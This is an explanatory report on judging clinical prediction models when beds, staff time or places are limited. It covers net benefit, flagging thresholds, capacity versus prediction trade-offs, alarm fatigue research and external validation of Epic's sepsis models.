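*Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models* (Singh, Shah and Vickers, 2023) calculates realised net benefit for a hypothetical model for admitting patients to intensive care. If the hospital has three free beds and cannot add more, the limit is absolute, and a fourth patient cannot be admitted however high their risk. If the hospital can convert surgical beds for patients at very high risk, the limit is relative. Converting beds recovers some of the benefit lost to the limit, but each false positive then does more harm.

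In an invented example, six patients have well-calibrated risks of 90%, 80%, 70%, 60%, 40% and 30% of needing intensive care, and doctors would give an available bed to anyone with a risk above 20%. At that threshold, a false positive cancels a quarter of a true positive, so a bed for the first patient is worth 0.9 − 0.1 × 1/4, or 0.875 true positives. Beds for all six are worth 3.125. With only three beds, the hospital gets 2.25 by choosing the patients at highest risk and about 1.56, on average, by choosing at random.

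Converting a surgical bed means postponing somebody's operation, so suppose that doctors would do it only for a patient whose risk is above 50%. At this threshold, one false positive cancels one true positive. Converting a bed for the patient with a 60% risk adds 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.2, and brings the total to 2.45. Converting another for the patient with a 40% risk would lower the total by 0.2. The hospital should therefore convert only one bed, although it would have admitted all six patients if it had already had enough beds.

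### Measures for a fixed number of places

When a service gives a fixed number of places to the people with the highest scores, positive predictive value and sensitivity at that capacity rank models in the same order, because both depend only on how many cases get a place. AUROC can rank them differently because it also depends on how well a model orders people who have no chance of a place.

*Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models* (Taseen and Ethier, 2021) compared four models this way at two hospitals in Sherbrooke, Quebec. The models predicted death within a year, and an alert would remind the doctor to discuss the patient's wishes and record whether the patient wanted resuscitation. Because doctors' time was the main constraint, the study set each model's threshold so that 10% of admissions would produce an alert. Doctors already recorded these wishes in 69% of admissions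 of patients who went on to die within a year. If doctors acted on every alert, the least useful model would raise that share by 5.4 percentage points and the most useful by 10.7.

The four AUROCs ran from 0.79 to 0.86, which many researchers would call acceptable to good. Yet the least useful model needed about 11 alerts for each additional patient who benefited, twice as many as the most useful. Taseen and Ethier also calculated net benefit, with a penalty for time spent on patients who lived longer than a year. They inferred how heavily doctors weigh that time from the discussions doctors already held. By this measure, only two of the four models were better than usual care.

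When the number of places is fixed, the timing of a prediction also matters. Mišić, Rajaram and Gabel (2021), in *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support*, used records of 19,331 surgical admissions at a University of California, Los Angeles hospital. In 969 cases, the patient returned through the emergency department within 30 days and was readmitted. They simulated a clinician who could see eight patients per working day before discharge, always choosing those with the highest predicted risk of readmission. Two of the models were existing scores, LACE and HOSPITAL, which staff can calculate only on the day of discharge.

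| Model | AUROC | Prediction available | Readmitted patients seen, Mondays only | Readmitted patients seen, Monday to Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model with laboratory results | 0.854 | Soon after surgery | 258 | 672 |
| New model without laboratory results | 0.728 | Soon after surgery | 155 | 502 |
| LACE | 0.737 | Day of discharge | 91 | 456 |
| HOSPITAL | 0.717 | Day of discharge | 86 | 437 |

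The new model without laboratory results had a slightly lower AUROC than LACE, but on the Monday schedule the clinician using it reached 70% more of the patients who were later readmitted. The clinician could use the new model to choose among all patients still in hospital after surgery, but could use LACE only for those going home that Monday.

The most accurate model came first on both schedules, so better prediction helped. A clinician working only on Mondays found three times as many of these patients with it as with HOSPITAL. Working five days a week reduced the ratio to about one and a half, because seeing more patients can make up for a poorer ranking, but the lead grew from 172 patients to 235. The lead would disappear only if the clinician could see nearly everyone.

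### How many people to flag

In the model Chan and colleagues use, a flag prompts people to ask for a place, or a doctor to offer it, but does not itself give anyone a place. Some flagged people never ask, and some people ask without a flag. If there are more requests than places, the service chooses at random.

Their worked example has 100 people whose need for the service is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an algorithm that ranks them perfectly. A flagged person has a 60% chance of requesting the service, and anyone else has a 10% chance. Flagging the 40 neediest people produces about 30 requests, 24 from flagged people and 6 from the rest. If the service has 40 places, 10 stay empty, and it should flag 60 people to fill them. If it has only 10 places, there are more requests than places, and some people with less need get in ahead of people with more. The service should then flag 30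 people.

It should not flag many fewer people than that, even with so few places. If it flagged only 10, 9 of the 15 requests would come from unflagged people, whose need is lower on average.

In this example, empty places are a bigger problem than crowding out people with greater need. With 40 places, flagging 60 people instead of 40 raises the total need the service meets from 21 to 26. With 10 places, flagging 30 people instead of 40 only raises the average need of those served from 0.70 to 0.71. Crowding out would matter more with different response rates.

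Chan and colleagues prove a general rule for this setting. The service flags the larger of two shares of people: the share that gives the highest average need among those who ask, and the share that fills every place. In their sepsis simulation, commonly used thresholds served up to 40% fewer patients who needed care than the best threshold did.

In the same simulation, the model with an AUROC of 0.806 reached up to 22.8% more patients who needed care than the model with 0.826, when each used its own best threshold. This can happen when one model is better at strict thresholds and the other at loose ones. AUROC covers all thresholds, but a service with limited places uses only some of them. Chan and colleagues propose an "operational AUC" that covers only the thresholds a service would use given its capacity and how people respond to flags. Calculating it requires estimates of capacity and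 response, which a hospital can usually get from its own records. A developer testing a model elsewhere will not have these estimates.

### Care planning at Stanford

In *A framework for making predictive models useful in practice*, Jung, Kashyap and colleagues (2020) simulated several of these limits together. They studied Stanford's plan to use predictions of death within 12 months to prompt advance care planning, meaning conversations about patients' wishes. They trained the prediction model on 97,683 past admissions.

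To test the model, the researchers asked an experienced palliative care nurse to read the charts of newly admitted patients, without seeing the model's output, and judge whether each patient's death within a year would be a surprise. The nurse would not have been surprised by the deaths of 29% of the 178 patients in the analysis, and the researchers treated these patients as suitable for a conversation. The model had an AUROC of 0.86 (95% confidence interval 0.80 to 0.92). This measures agreement with one nurse's judgement, since the researchers didn't wait to see who died.

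The simulation drew patients at random from the 178, at an average of 9.4 admissions a day, and ran for 5,000 days. In the best case, every suitable patient the model flagged had a conversation. The researchers then added obstacles and measured how much of the best-case benefit was left.

| Obstacle | Share of best-case benefit left |
|---|---|
| 30% of suitable patients decline | Just under 75% |
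| Staff have time for one conversation a day | Just under 50% |
| A conversation takes two days to arrange and complete, on average | About 75% |
| A conversation takes four days, on average | 62.5% |
| 10% decline, three conversations a day, two days on average | About 66% |

Early discharge matters because 57% of patients stay for three days or less, and staff often need time to bring relatives together. With capacity for five conversations a day, the benefit was close to the best case, because more than four patients were suitable on only a few days.

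The hospital could respond by hiring staff or by following up patients after they go home. In the scenario with all three obstacles, an outpatient service that reached half of the missed patients raised the benefit from about 66% to 76% of the best case, and one that reached all of them raised it to about 90%. At every starting capacity, the service that reached half added more benefit than one extra inpatient conversation a day. Extra inpatient staff can't help patients who have already left, but an outpatient service can reach them as well as those the staff had no time for. The comparison excludes the cost of setting up and running each option, so it doesn't show which one the hospital should choose.

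The simulation probably underestimates the effect of scarce time, because its daily limit counts only conversations with suitable patients and leaves out those with wrongly flagged patients. Staff with time for one conversation a day would sometimes spend it on a wrongly flagged patient, so less than half of the benefit would remain.

To put a value on each outcome, Jung and colleagues used health spending in the six months after discharge.

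| Outcome | Spending per patient |
|---|---|
| Suitable, conversation held | $28,613 |
| Suitable, no conversation | $37,085 |
| Unsuitable, conversation held | $14,970 |
| Unsuitable, no conversation | $11,646 |

The first two figures come from a randomised trial of hospital palliative care consultations, with costs from 2002 and 2003 that the researchers adjusted for inflation. The last is half the average annual spending on Americans in poor health, and the third is that amount plus the cost of a consultation. The differences between these figures give the gain of about $8,400 and the loss of about $3,300 that determined the earlier choice between Models A and B.

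The trial is better evidence than a guess, but it tested a specialist palliative care team, while general medical staff would hold the conversations at Stanford. The gain is also a small difference between two large numbers. If the first two figures were each wrong by 10% in opposite directions, a correct conversation could save as little as $1,900 or as much as $15,000. Partly for this reason, Jung and colleagues report their results as shares of the best case. If a conversation saves less than they assumed, the best case and the realised benefit both shrink, so the share changes less than the dollar amount.

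Spending is also an odd measure of success for this programme. A patient who asks for every possible treatment during the conversation may cost more to treat, and the simulation would count that as a loss. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that the real aim is care that matches patients' wishes, which is hard to measure. Stanford's hospital medicine service deployed a 12-month mortality model for these conversations, according to *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models*.

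### More places or better predictions

A hospital or government agency with money to spend can improve its model or pay for more places. Perdomo (2023), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, compares the two with a prediction-access ratio:

prediction-access ratio = gain from slightly more places / gain from slightly better predictions

If the ratio is 3, adding places is the better investment unless it costs more than three times as much as an equal improvement in prediction.

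Perdomo calculates the ratio for a programme that serves the people it expects to benefit most. If benefits follow a normal distribution, the ratio is γ/α, where α is the share of the population the programme can serve and γ² is the share of the variation in benefit that its predictions explain. A programme with places for 5% of people and predictions that explain 25% of the variation has a ratio of about 0.5/0.05, or 10. The ratio is high because places are scarce and many people who would benefit go without. When the benefit is a yes-or-no outcome, such as finding a job, the ratio is almost always higher still.

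Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, apply the ratio to programmes that try to find the people in greatest need. The value of such a programme, V, is the share of the worst-off people that it screens. It depends on the programme's capacity, α, on the size of the worst-off group, β, and on R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions explain. For an increase of Δ in either capacity or R², the ratio is

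[V(α + Δ, β, R²) − V(α, β, R²)] / [V(α, β, R² + Δ) − V(α, β, R²)]

The calculation of V assumes a Gaussian model, in which predictions and outcomes both follow normal distributions and have a correlation of √R². Under this model, a programme that looks for the worst-off 20%, can screen 20% and has predictions with an R² of 0.25 will find about 44% of the people it is looking for. Raising capacity to 30% would increase this to about 58%, whereas raising R² to 0.35 would increase it to about 49%. The ratio of the first gain to the second is about 2.5.

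Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues prove that, for small improvements, the ratio is at least 1 when R² is between 0.15 and 0.85, the worst-off group makes up between 3% and 50% of the population, and capacity is no larger than that group. They argue that most existing programmes meet these conditions, so most would find more people in need by screening more people than by improving predictions, if the two cost the same. If extra capacity cost four times as much, improving predictions would be the better investment in many more cases, though not where capacity is very small.

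Improving prediction matters most when the model explains almost none or almost all of the variation. With an R² of zero, a programme is choosing people at random, so even a weak prediction helps a lot. Part of this effect comes from measuring accuracy by R². Raising R² from 0 to 0.01 raises the correlation from 0 to 0.1, but raising it from 0.25 to 0.26 raises the correlation by only about 0.01. When predictions are nearly perfect and there are just enough places for the worst-off group, the programme already screens almost everyone it should. Extra places would go mainly to people outside that group, so correcting the last errors in prediction helps more than adding places.

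The researchers checked these results on German records covering 274,515 jobseekers. They trained a model to predict how long each person would stay out of work, using people who became unemployed in 2010 and 2011, and tested it on people who became unemployed in 2015. Its R² was 0.15, which is typical for such predictions. About 15% of spells lasted more than a year, the German definition of long-term unemployment. Screening the 10% of jobseekers with the longest predicted spells would find 28% of the long-term unemployed, and screening 25% would find 56%. Finding three-quarters of them would require screening about 40%.

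With this model, adding ten percentage points of capacity helped identify more of the long-term unemployed than raising R² by 0.1 did, at least while capacity was no larger than the target group. A decision tree simple enough to print on one sheet of paper identified between 1% and 8% fewer of the people at risk, depending on capacity. An office could make up the difference by screening a few more people.

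These findings apply only to some kinds of programme. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues count a false positive as harmless, which is reasonable for an interview at an employment office but not for a biopsy. Perdomo's results also hold only if most people would benefit from the service. When an intervention can injure people who don't need it, a good prediction also protects them, and adding places could do harm.

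The Gaussian model is another simplification. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with calculations on a programme's own data and adds other options, such as larger cash grants to poor households in Ethiopia. It concludes that no general theory can identify which investment is best everywhere. It cites a study by Mashiat and colleagues of help for tenants facing eviction, in which choosing individual tenants was much better than choosing whole neighbourhoods. In Wisconsin's schools, by contrast, individual predictions added little to what was already known about each school and district.

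### Assumptions about people and treatments

A simulation uses real predictions and outcomes, so it can show how a limit on time or beds changes the value of the predictions. The researchers have to assume how people will respond to a flag and whether the action will work, so the simulation can't show either.

Mišić and colleagues assumed that a visit from the clinician would prevent 10% of readmissions. On the Monday schedule, this meant 26 fewer readmissions with the best model and 9 fewer with HOSPITAL. *Beyond predictive metrics*, a summary of the study, reports that using LACE or HOSPITAL would lose money if visits prevented less than about 6% to 7% of readmissions. Based on the study's costs, the best model would break even at about 2% on the Monday schedule and 5% on the five-day one. A better model can therefore break even with a less effective treatment, but if the visits prevented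 no readmissions, all four models would lose the same amount.

Taseen and Ethier assumed that doctors act on every alert, and they included a fifth "model" that produced random numbers to show the effect of this assumption. Doctors had not recorded the wishes of 31% of the dying patients, so acting on alerts for a random 10% of admissions would raise the share of dying patients with recorded wishes by about 3 percentage points. The least useful real model raised it by 5.4 points under the same assumption, so random alerts would have produced more than half of its apparent benefit. In practice, doctors would soon learn to ignore random alerts.

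A simulation's result sometimes does little more than restate an assumption. *Quantifying the Impact of Capacity Constraints in Economic Evaluations* (Wright, Newman and Payne, 2021) simulated a genetic test that identifies lung cancer patients in England who could benefit from the drug crizotinib. Three obstacles together removed 83% of the test's value. Confusion at hospitals about how to get funding for the test removed 77% by itself, far more than any shortage in the laboratories. That 77% follows directly from the assumption, based on testing rates in nine countries, that only 23% of patients were at hospitals that understood the funding rules.

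The response rate is the most doubtful of these inputs because it may depend on the model. In the main version of Chan and colleagues' simulation, a flag increases a person's chance of getting care equally whether the system flags 30 people or 300. If more flags cause alert fatigue, the best number to flag is lower than in the simulation.

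## Experiments and hospital records on alert fatigue

In laboratory experiments, people respond less often to alarms that are usually wrong. Most alerts about rare events are wrong even when the detector is good.

### Why most alerts about rare events are false

Suppose 1% of patients have a dangerous condition. A detector flags 90% of the patients who have it (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of those who don't (its specificity). Among 1,000 patients, it flags 9 of the 10 who have the condition and 99 of the 990 who don't. Only 9 of its 108 alerts are true, a positive predictive value of about 8%.

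In general, if p is the base rate,

positive predictive value = sensitivity × p / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

When p is small, specificity matters far more than sensitivity. Raising the detector's sensitivity to 100% adds one true alert and increases its positive predictive value to only 9%. Raising its specificity to 99% instead cuts the false alerts from 99 to about 10, so nearly half of the alerts are true.

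A detector has to be better when the event it looks for is rarer. If 100 of every million events on a company's network are part of an attack, security software with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity will produce about 10,100 alerts, of which 99 will be true.

When the event is common, even a poor detector gives mostly true alerts. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, used an alarm that caught 80% of faults and gave false alarms in 40% of normal cases. They raised the share of true alarms from 10% to 90% by changing only how common faults were, from about 5% of cases to 82%.

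### How people respond to unreliable alarms

In a 1984 book, the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz described experiments in which volunteers expected a painful electric shock that the experimenter then cancelled. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* reports that every false alarm made the warnings less credible. In one version, volunteers received three warnings and had three minutes to protect themselves. Most who protected themselves did so right after the first warning, so its credibility mattered most.

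In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarm's reliability, so when a quarter of the alarms were true, they responded to roughly a quarter of them. The rest responded to all of the alarms or to none. In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, a dissertation on the same research, Bliss (1993) also reports that the urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task changed response rates only modestly.

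Probability matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 75% of alarms are true, and missing a true alarm is as bad as responding to a false one, a person who responds to every alarm is right 75% of the time. A person who responds to a random 75% of them is right only about 63% of the time, because they miss some true alarms and still respond to some false ones.

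In the running example, staff who matched would act on 60% of Model A's flags and 27% of Model B's.

| | People with the disease followed up | Healthy people followed up | Net benefit at a 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, staff act on every flag | 60 | 40 | 0.056 |
| Model B, staff act on every flag | 90 | 240 | 0.063 |
| Model A, staff match | 36 | 24 | 0.033 |
| Model B, staff match | 25 | 65 | 0.017 |

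Compared with staff using Model A, staff using Model B would follow up more healthy people and about 11 fewer people with the disease, so Model A would be better at every threshold.

Manzey and colleagues found that average response rates can hide large differences between people. In the first of their four experiments, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant, ordering supplies while an alarm warned them of faulty products. At the lower levels of reliability, the average response rate looked as if students responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. But among the 35 students whose alarms were true half of the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of the alarms, 3 responded to nearly all of them, and the other 16 responded to some and ignored others. A hospital whose staff act on 27% of Model B's flags might likewise have a few nurses who respond to almost every flag and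 many who respond to almost none. The average net benefit would be the same as if every nurse acted on 27% of flags, but a patient's chance of follow-up would depend on who was on shift.

The students also had good reason to ignore unreliable alarms. They gained two points for a correct response and lost two for a wrong one, so their threshold was 50%. They earned the most points by ignoring alarms that were true less than half the time, which also left them more time to order supplies. A doctor with a 10% threshold would be wrong to ignore Model B, because 27% of its flags are true. Nurses who know how much harm a missed case does might respond more often than the students did.

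Model B could lose its lead even if staff did not match their response rate exactly to the flags' positive predictive value. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, pooled earlier experiments and found that the rate at which people obeyed alarms without checking them rose with positive predictive value, with a slope of 0.74. Exact matching would give a slope of 1, but at 0.74 staff would still act on Model B's flags 24 percentage points less often than on Model A's. If they acted on all of Model A's flags, they would act on 76% of Model B's, and Model B needs at least 88% to stay ahead at a 10% threshold.

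This calculation leaves out people who check an alarm before deciding. Schuler found that people checked more often when alarms were less reliable. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students could look at the underlying data before responding, and they ignored far fewer alarms. This improvement persisted when checking took more work, but giving the students a second task at the same time affected it. A nurse with a full ward may not have time to check, and neither may a user with dozens of an AI agent's actions to approve.

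People can also rely on an aid too much. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, citing Wickens and Dixon (2007) among others, reports that people would do better without an aid when its reliability is below about 75%, but may keep using it anyway. Reliability here is the share of all outputs that are correct, so it has the same weakness as accuracy. The detector in the 1% condition is 90% reliable, well above that threshold, but 92% of its alerts are false.

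The type of error also matters. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports two experiments. In the first, an early warning sound helped people spot a road hazard about 0.4 seconds sooner, even though the timing was wrong in 20% of cases. In the second, the errors included false alarms, and the warnings did not help at any level of reliability. The frequency of hazards also differed between the experiments, so false alarms may not explain the whole difference.

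Outside the laboratory, the evidence for a "cry wolf" effect is mixed. About three-quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms. A 2019 survey of more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States, described in Nautilus, found that residents of areas with many false alarms were among the most likely to take shelter. Most people had little idea how often the warnings were false. However, earlier research linked high regional false alarm rates to more tornado deaths and injuries. In Carnation, Washington, a dam-failure siren went off by mistake eight times in four years. The mayor drove to the evacuation site each time and found nobody else there.

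A tornado warning is easier to take seriously than a typical hospital alert, partly because it is rarer. An intensive care nurse may hear more alarms in one shift than a town gets tornado warnings in decades. Sheltering is also a minor inconvenience compared with being caught outside, and the person who hears the warning is the one in danger.

### Alarm counts in intensive care

For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, for 31 days. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, which is 187 a day for each occupied bed, or about one every eight minutes.

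Four nurse scientists used heart tracings and other signals to check 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm. They judged 88.8% of the alarms to be false.

| Alarm | Number | True | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asystole (no heartbeat) | 792 | 260 | 67% |
| Ventricular fibrillation | 158 | 107 | 32% |
| Ventricular tachycardia | 3,861 | 502 | 87% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm | 4,361 | 224 | 95% |
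| Pause | 2,239 | 272 | 88% |
| Ventricular bradycardia | 1,260 | 40 | 97% |

A patient brushing their teeth can set off some of these alarms, because the movement creates a signal that resembles a dangerous rhythm.

Many true alarms did not call for treatment either. Guidelines recommend treating ventricular tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm, in hospital if it lasts 30 seconds or more. One patient, whose implanted device ended each episode, accounted for 334 of the 502 true alarms. Only 12 of the other 168 were for episodes that lasted 30 seconds or more. Counting false alarms, about one in 300 ventricular tachycardia alarms therefore signaled an episode that needed treatment. But all 12 episodes were life-threatening, so ignoring the alarms was not safe.

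Drew and colleagues counted alarms without measuring how nurses responded, so their study shows the conditions for alert fatigue but not its effects. They do describe a 2010 case in which a patient died after repeated alarms for a low heart rate. Nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing the alarms, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

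### Overload or habit

Doctors' computer systems record each response to an alert. A doctor overrides an alert by dismissing it without doing what it recommends. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites a review in which doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. Researchers commonly blame alert fatigue for such rates, but they use the term for two processes. One is overload, in which a doctor has too much information to pick out the useful alerts. The other is desensitisation, in which a doctor gradually stops noticing an alert they have seen many times.

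Overload and desensitisation need different remedies. A hospital could reduce overload by sending fewer uninformative alerts, and it might counter desensitisation by changing how an alert looks or retiring it after a few months.

Ancker and colleagues tested both explanations on three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at community clinics in and around New York. The records included about 1.27 million reminders for care such as vaccines and cancer screening, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

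For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder. They were also 10% less likely to accept one for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient in the same year. The number of patients or visits a clinician handled in a year made no difference to how often they accepted reminders.

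If the first of these associations is causal, adding reminders can reduce the number clinicians accept. Going from three reminders per visit to four would multiply the number sent by 1.33 and the acceptance rate by 0.70, so the number accepted would fall by about 7%. Going from one to two would raise the number accepted by 40%. To avoid the drop, a clinic that already sends three reminders per visit would have to remove one before adding another.

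The study is limited evidence of causation because it compared clinicians who had different patients. Patients with several illnesses trigger more reminders and also leave less time for each one. The analysis adjusted for the number of illnesses, but only roughly. Clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit accepted reminders more often, which fits the overload explanation poorly. The finding on repeated reminders also has an explanation other than fatigue, since a doctor who had a good reason to decline a reminder in March will probably decline it again in June.

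To test for desensitisation, the researchers followed six new reminders for at least six months each and found no decline in acceptance after launch. The test covered only 46 clinicians, however, and in an earlier study they cite, doctors' response rate to alerts asking them to recruit patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. Doctors may tire sooner of requests that help researchers than of reminders that help their own patients.

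Later research hasn't settled the matter. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* surveyed 70 nurses at a German hospital in 2024 and found no significant difference in alarm fatigue between those who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer. This agrees with Ancker and colleagues on workload, but such a small survey could easily miss a moderate difference. The review *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift overrode more of them and reported less vigilance than nurses who received fewer than 10. Those results rely partly on self-reports. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* concludes that researchers have not established how strongly the number of alarms affects fatigue, or agreed on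 how to measure it.

Interviews suggest that poor timing can make a relevant alert useless. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, one clinician described dismissing an alert about a patient's resuscitation status because it appeared when they opened the chart to do something else. Another participant felt no alert fatigue because the hospital's alerts were so poor that nobody relied on them.

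### What an override rate measures

A high override rate does not by itself show that anyone is making mistakes. Ancker and colleagues note that overrides are often justified, and most of them should be justified when most alerts are false.

Two doctors can have the same override rate but treat very different numbers of patients who need it. Suppose the detector for the 1% condition produces 108 alerts, of which 99 are false, and each doctor overrides 99 of them, a rate of 92%. The first doctor checks the alerts and overrides only the false ones, so all nine correctly flagged patients receive treatment. The second overrides 99 alerts at random, so on average fewer than one of those nine patients receives treatment.

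A useful alert can also appear in the records as a failure. In the New York clinics, a reminder counted as accepted only if the clinician clicked "accept" or opened the set of orders it suggested. A doctor who dismissed a reminder about a flu vaccine and then ordered the vaccine in the usual way would appear to have ignored the reminder.

Still, some overrides are harmful. Ancker and colleagues cite research linking overrides to medication errors and serious injuries, including deaths, when doctors missed important information. They also cite a study that found more inappropriate overrides when several noncritical alerts arrived at once. This is stronger evidence of alert fatigue than a high override rate, which also includes appropriate overrides. To estimate the harm in their own hospital, researchers would have to review a sample of overrides and judge how many were wrong, as Drew and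 colleagues did with alarms.

### Removing, tiering and suppressing alerts

The simplest remedy is to stop sending irrelevant alerts. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which the override rate fell after a hospital did this. But the rate can fall without any change in doctors' behaviour. Suppose doctors override all of a system's 80 irrelevant alerts and half of its 20 relevant ones, an override rate of 90%. If the hospital removes the irrelevant alerts, the rate drops to 50%, even though doctors still act on only 10 alerts. The change saves doctors time, but it has reduced fatigue only if they now act on more than 10 of the relevant alerts.

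Repeated alerts are another candidate for removal. They made up more than a quarter of the reminders and almost a third of the drug warnings that a typical clinician in New York received. Ancker and colleagues call them a promising target, but their study did not test the effect of removing them.

In intensive care, changing the settings for individual patients could remove more alarms than silencing a whole category. Guidelines call for no treatment of accelerated ventricular rhythm in hospital, so the San Francisco units could have silenced all 4,361 of those alarms, about 1% of the audible total. A single patient with a long-standing irregular heartbeat set off 30,729 alarms in six days, or about 8%. Most of these either signaled a heart rate just above the default limit of 130 or repeated a diagnosis the staff already knew. A nurse could have raised the limit to 150 and switched the alarm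 for the known diagnosis to a silent message.

Delaying an alarm briefly can also help when a problem matters only if it lasts. One of the San Francisco units used an alarm for signs that the heart muscle was short of oxygen, which count as meaningful only if they last a minute. Of its 6,196 alarms, 91% ended sooner. Waiting a minute would have prevented those and delayed the remaining 542 by a minute.

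Tiering keeps all the alerts but marks some as more urgent. If Models A and B are one model with two thresholds, a hospital could put the 100 highest scores in an urgent tier, where 60% of flags are true, and the other 230 in a routine tier, where 13% are true. If staff followed up 60% of urgent flags and 13% of routine ones, they would reach about 40 people with the disease, compared with 25 when all of Model B's flags look the same. Net benefit at a 10% threshold would double, from 0.017 to 0.034. The urgent tier alone would give 0.033, so if the routine flags distracted staff even slightly, the hospital would do better without them.

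There is little evidence on how well tiering works. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reports that single-hospital studies have shown tiering and two other remedies to be feasible. One requires doctors to give a reason before they override a severe alert. The other uses machine learning to suppress alerts that a particular doctor tends to ignore. Suppressing those alerts would certainly lower the override rate, but it treats past overrides as correct. If a doctor has been wrongly dismissing warnings about a dangerous drug combination, the software would stop showing them.

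Hospital staff sometimes reduce the number of alarms themselves when the hospital does not. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors. The effects were mainly negative in 30 studies and mainly positive in 14. In some cases, staff had deliberately switched alarms off.

A hospital can also make alerts quicker to check. The San Francisco monitors recorded seven views of the heart's electrical activity but displayed only two. In 8 of the 51 false alarms for ventricular fibrillation, only one of the seven views clearly showed that the patient's heart was beating normally. That view was often not on the screen, so a nurse had to print all seven to see it. Drew and colleagues recommend that monitors use every available view before sounding an alarm, which would prevent some false alarms without nurses having to check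 anything.

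## Sepsis alerts under different study designs

In sepsis, the body damages its own organs while reacting to an infection. Earlier antibiotics might prevent some of the damage. Many hospitals have installed sepsis alerts, and researchers have judged them by checking predictions against patient records, by comparing results before and after an alert went live, and by randomising patients or wards. One widely used model did badly when checked against patient records but fairly well in randomised testing.

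### The Epic model at a new hospital

Epic Systems, which supplies the records software for more than half of US hospitals, released a sepsis model in 2018 and reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. With the alert threshold set at a score of 6, the model flagged 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis (67%).

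About one in eight flagged patients had sepsis. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, if staff reassessed patients every time the score passed 6, they would need 109 assessments to find one case of sepsis occurring within the next four hours.

Of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged, 660 received antibiotics on time, so an alert might have improved care for only the other 183. They made up one in every 38 patients the model flagged, with or without sepsis. Doctors also gave timely antibiotics to 60% of the patients with sepsis whom the model missed. The other 40%, roughly 680 patients, were treated late. The model therefore flagged only about a fifth of the patients with sepsis who were treated late, the group that most needed an alert.

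Epic replied that the study had used a low threshold, which produces more false alarms. A higher threshold would have missed even more cases, and changing the threshold does not affect the AUROC. Epic and the researchers disagreed more deeply about what counts as sepsis. Epic had trained the model on billing codes and counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that the researchers did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, but considered its definition too imprecise to be useful to patients.

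A model trained this way can do well by detecting that a doctor is already worried. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the Epic model's performance fell from 87% to 63% when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% with only data from before anyone ordered a blood culture.

Michigan's result did not hold everywhere. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the first version of the Epic sepsis model gave AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once.

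### Epic's second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. The first version used the same weights at every hospital, while the second is a set of decision trees that Epic can retrain on each hospital's own records. Epic also stopped using billing codes to define sepsis and adopted Sepsis-3, an international definition based on signs of infection and organ damage.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. They set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of cases.

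| Version 2 | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold score (out of 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case of sepsis in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Median lead over clinicians, when correct (hours) | 7.1 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 3.2 |

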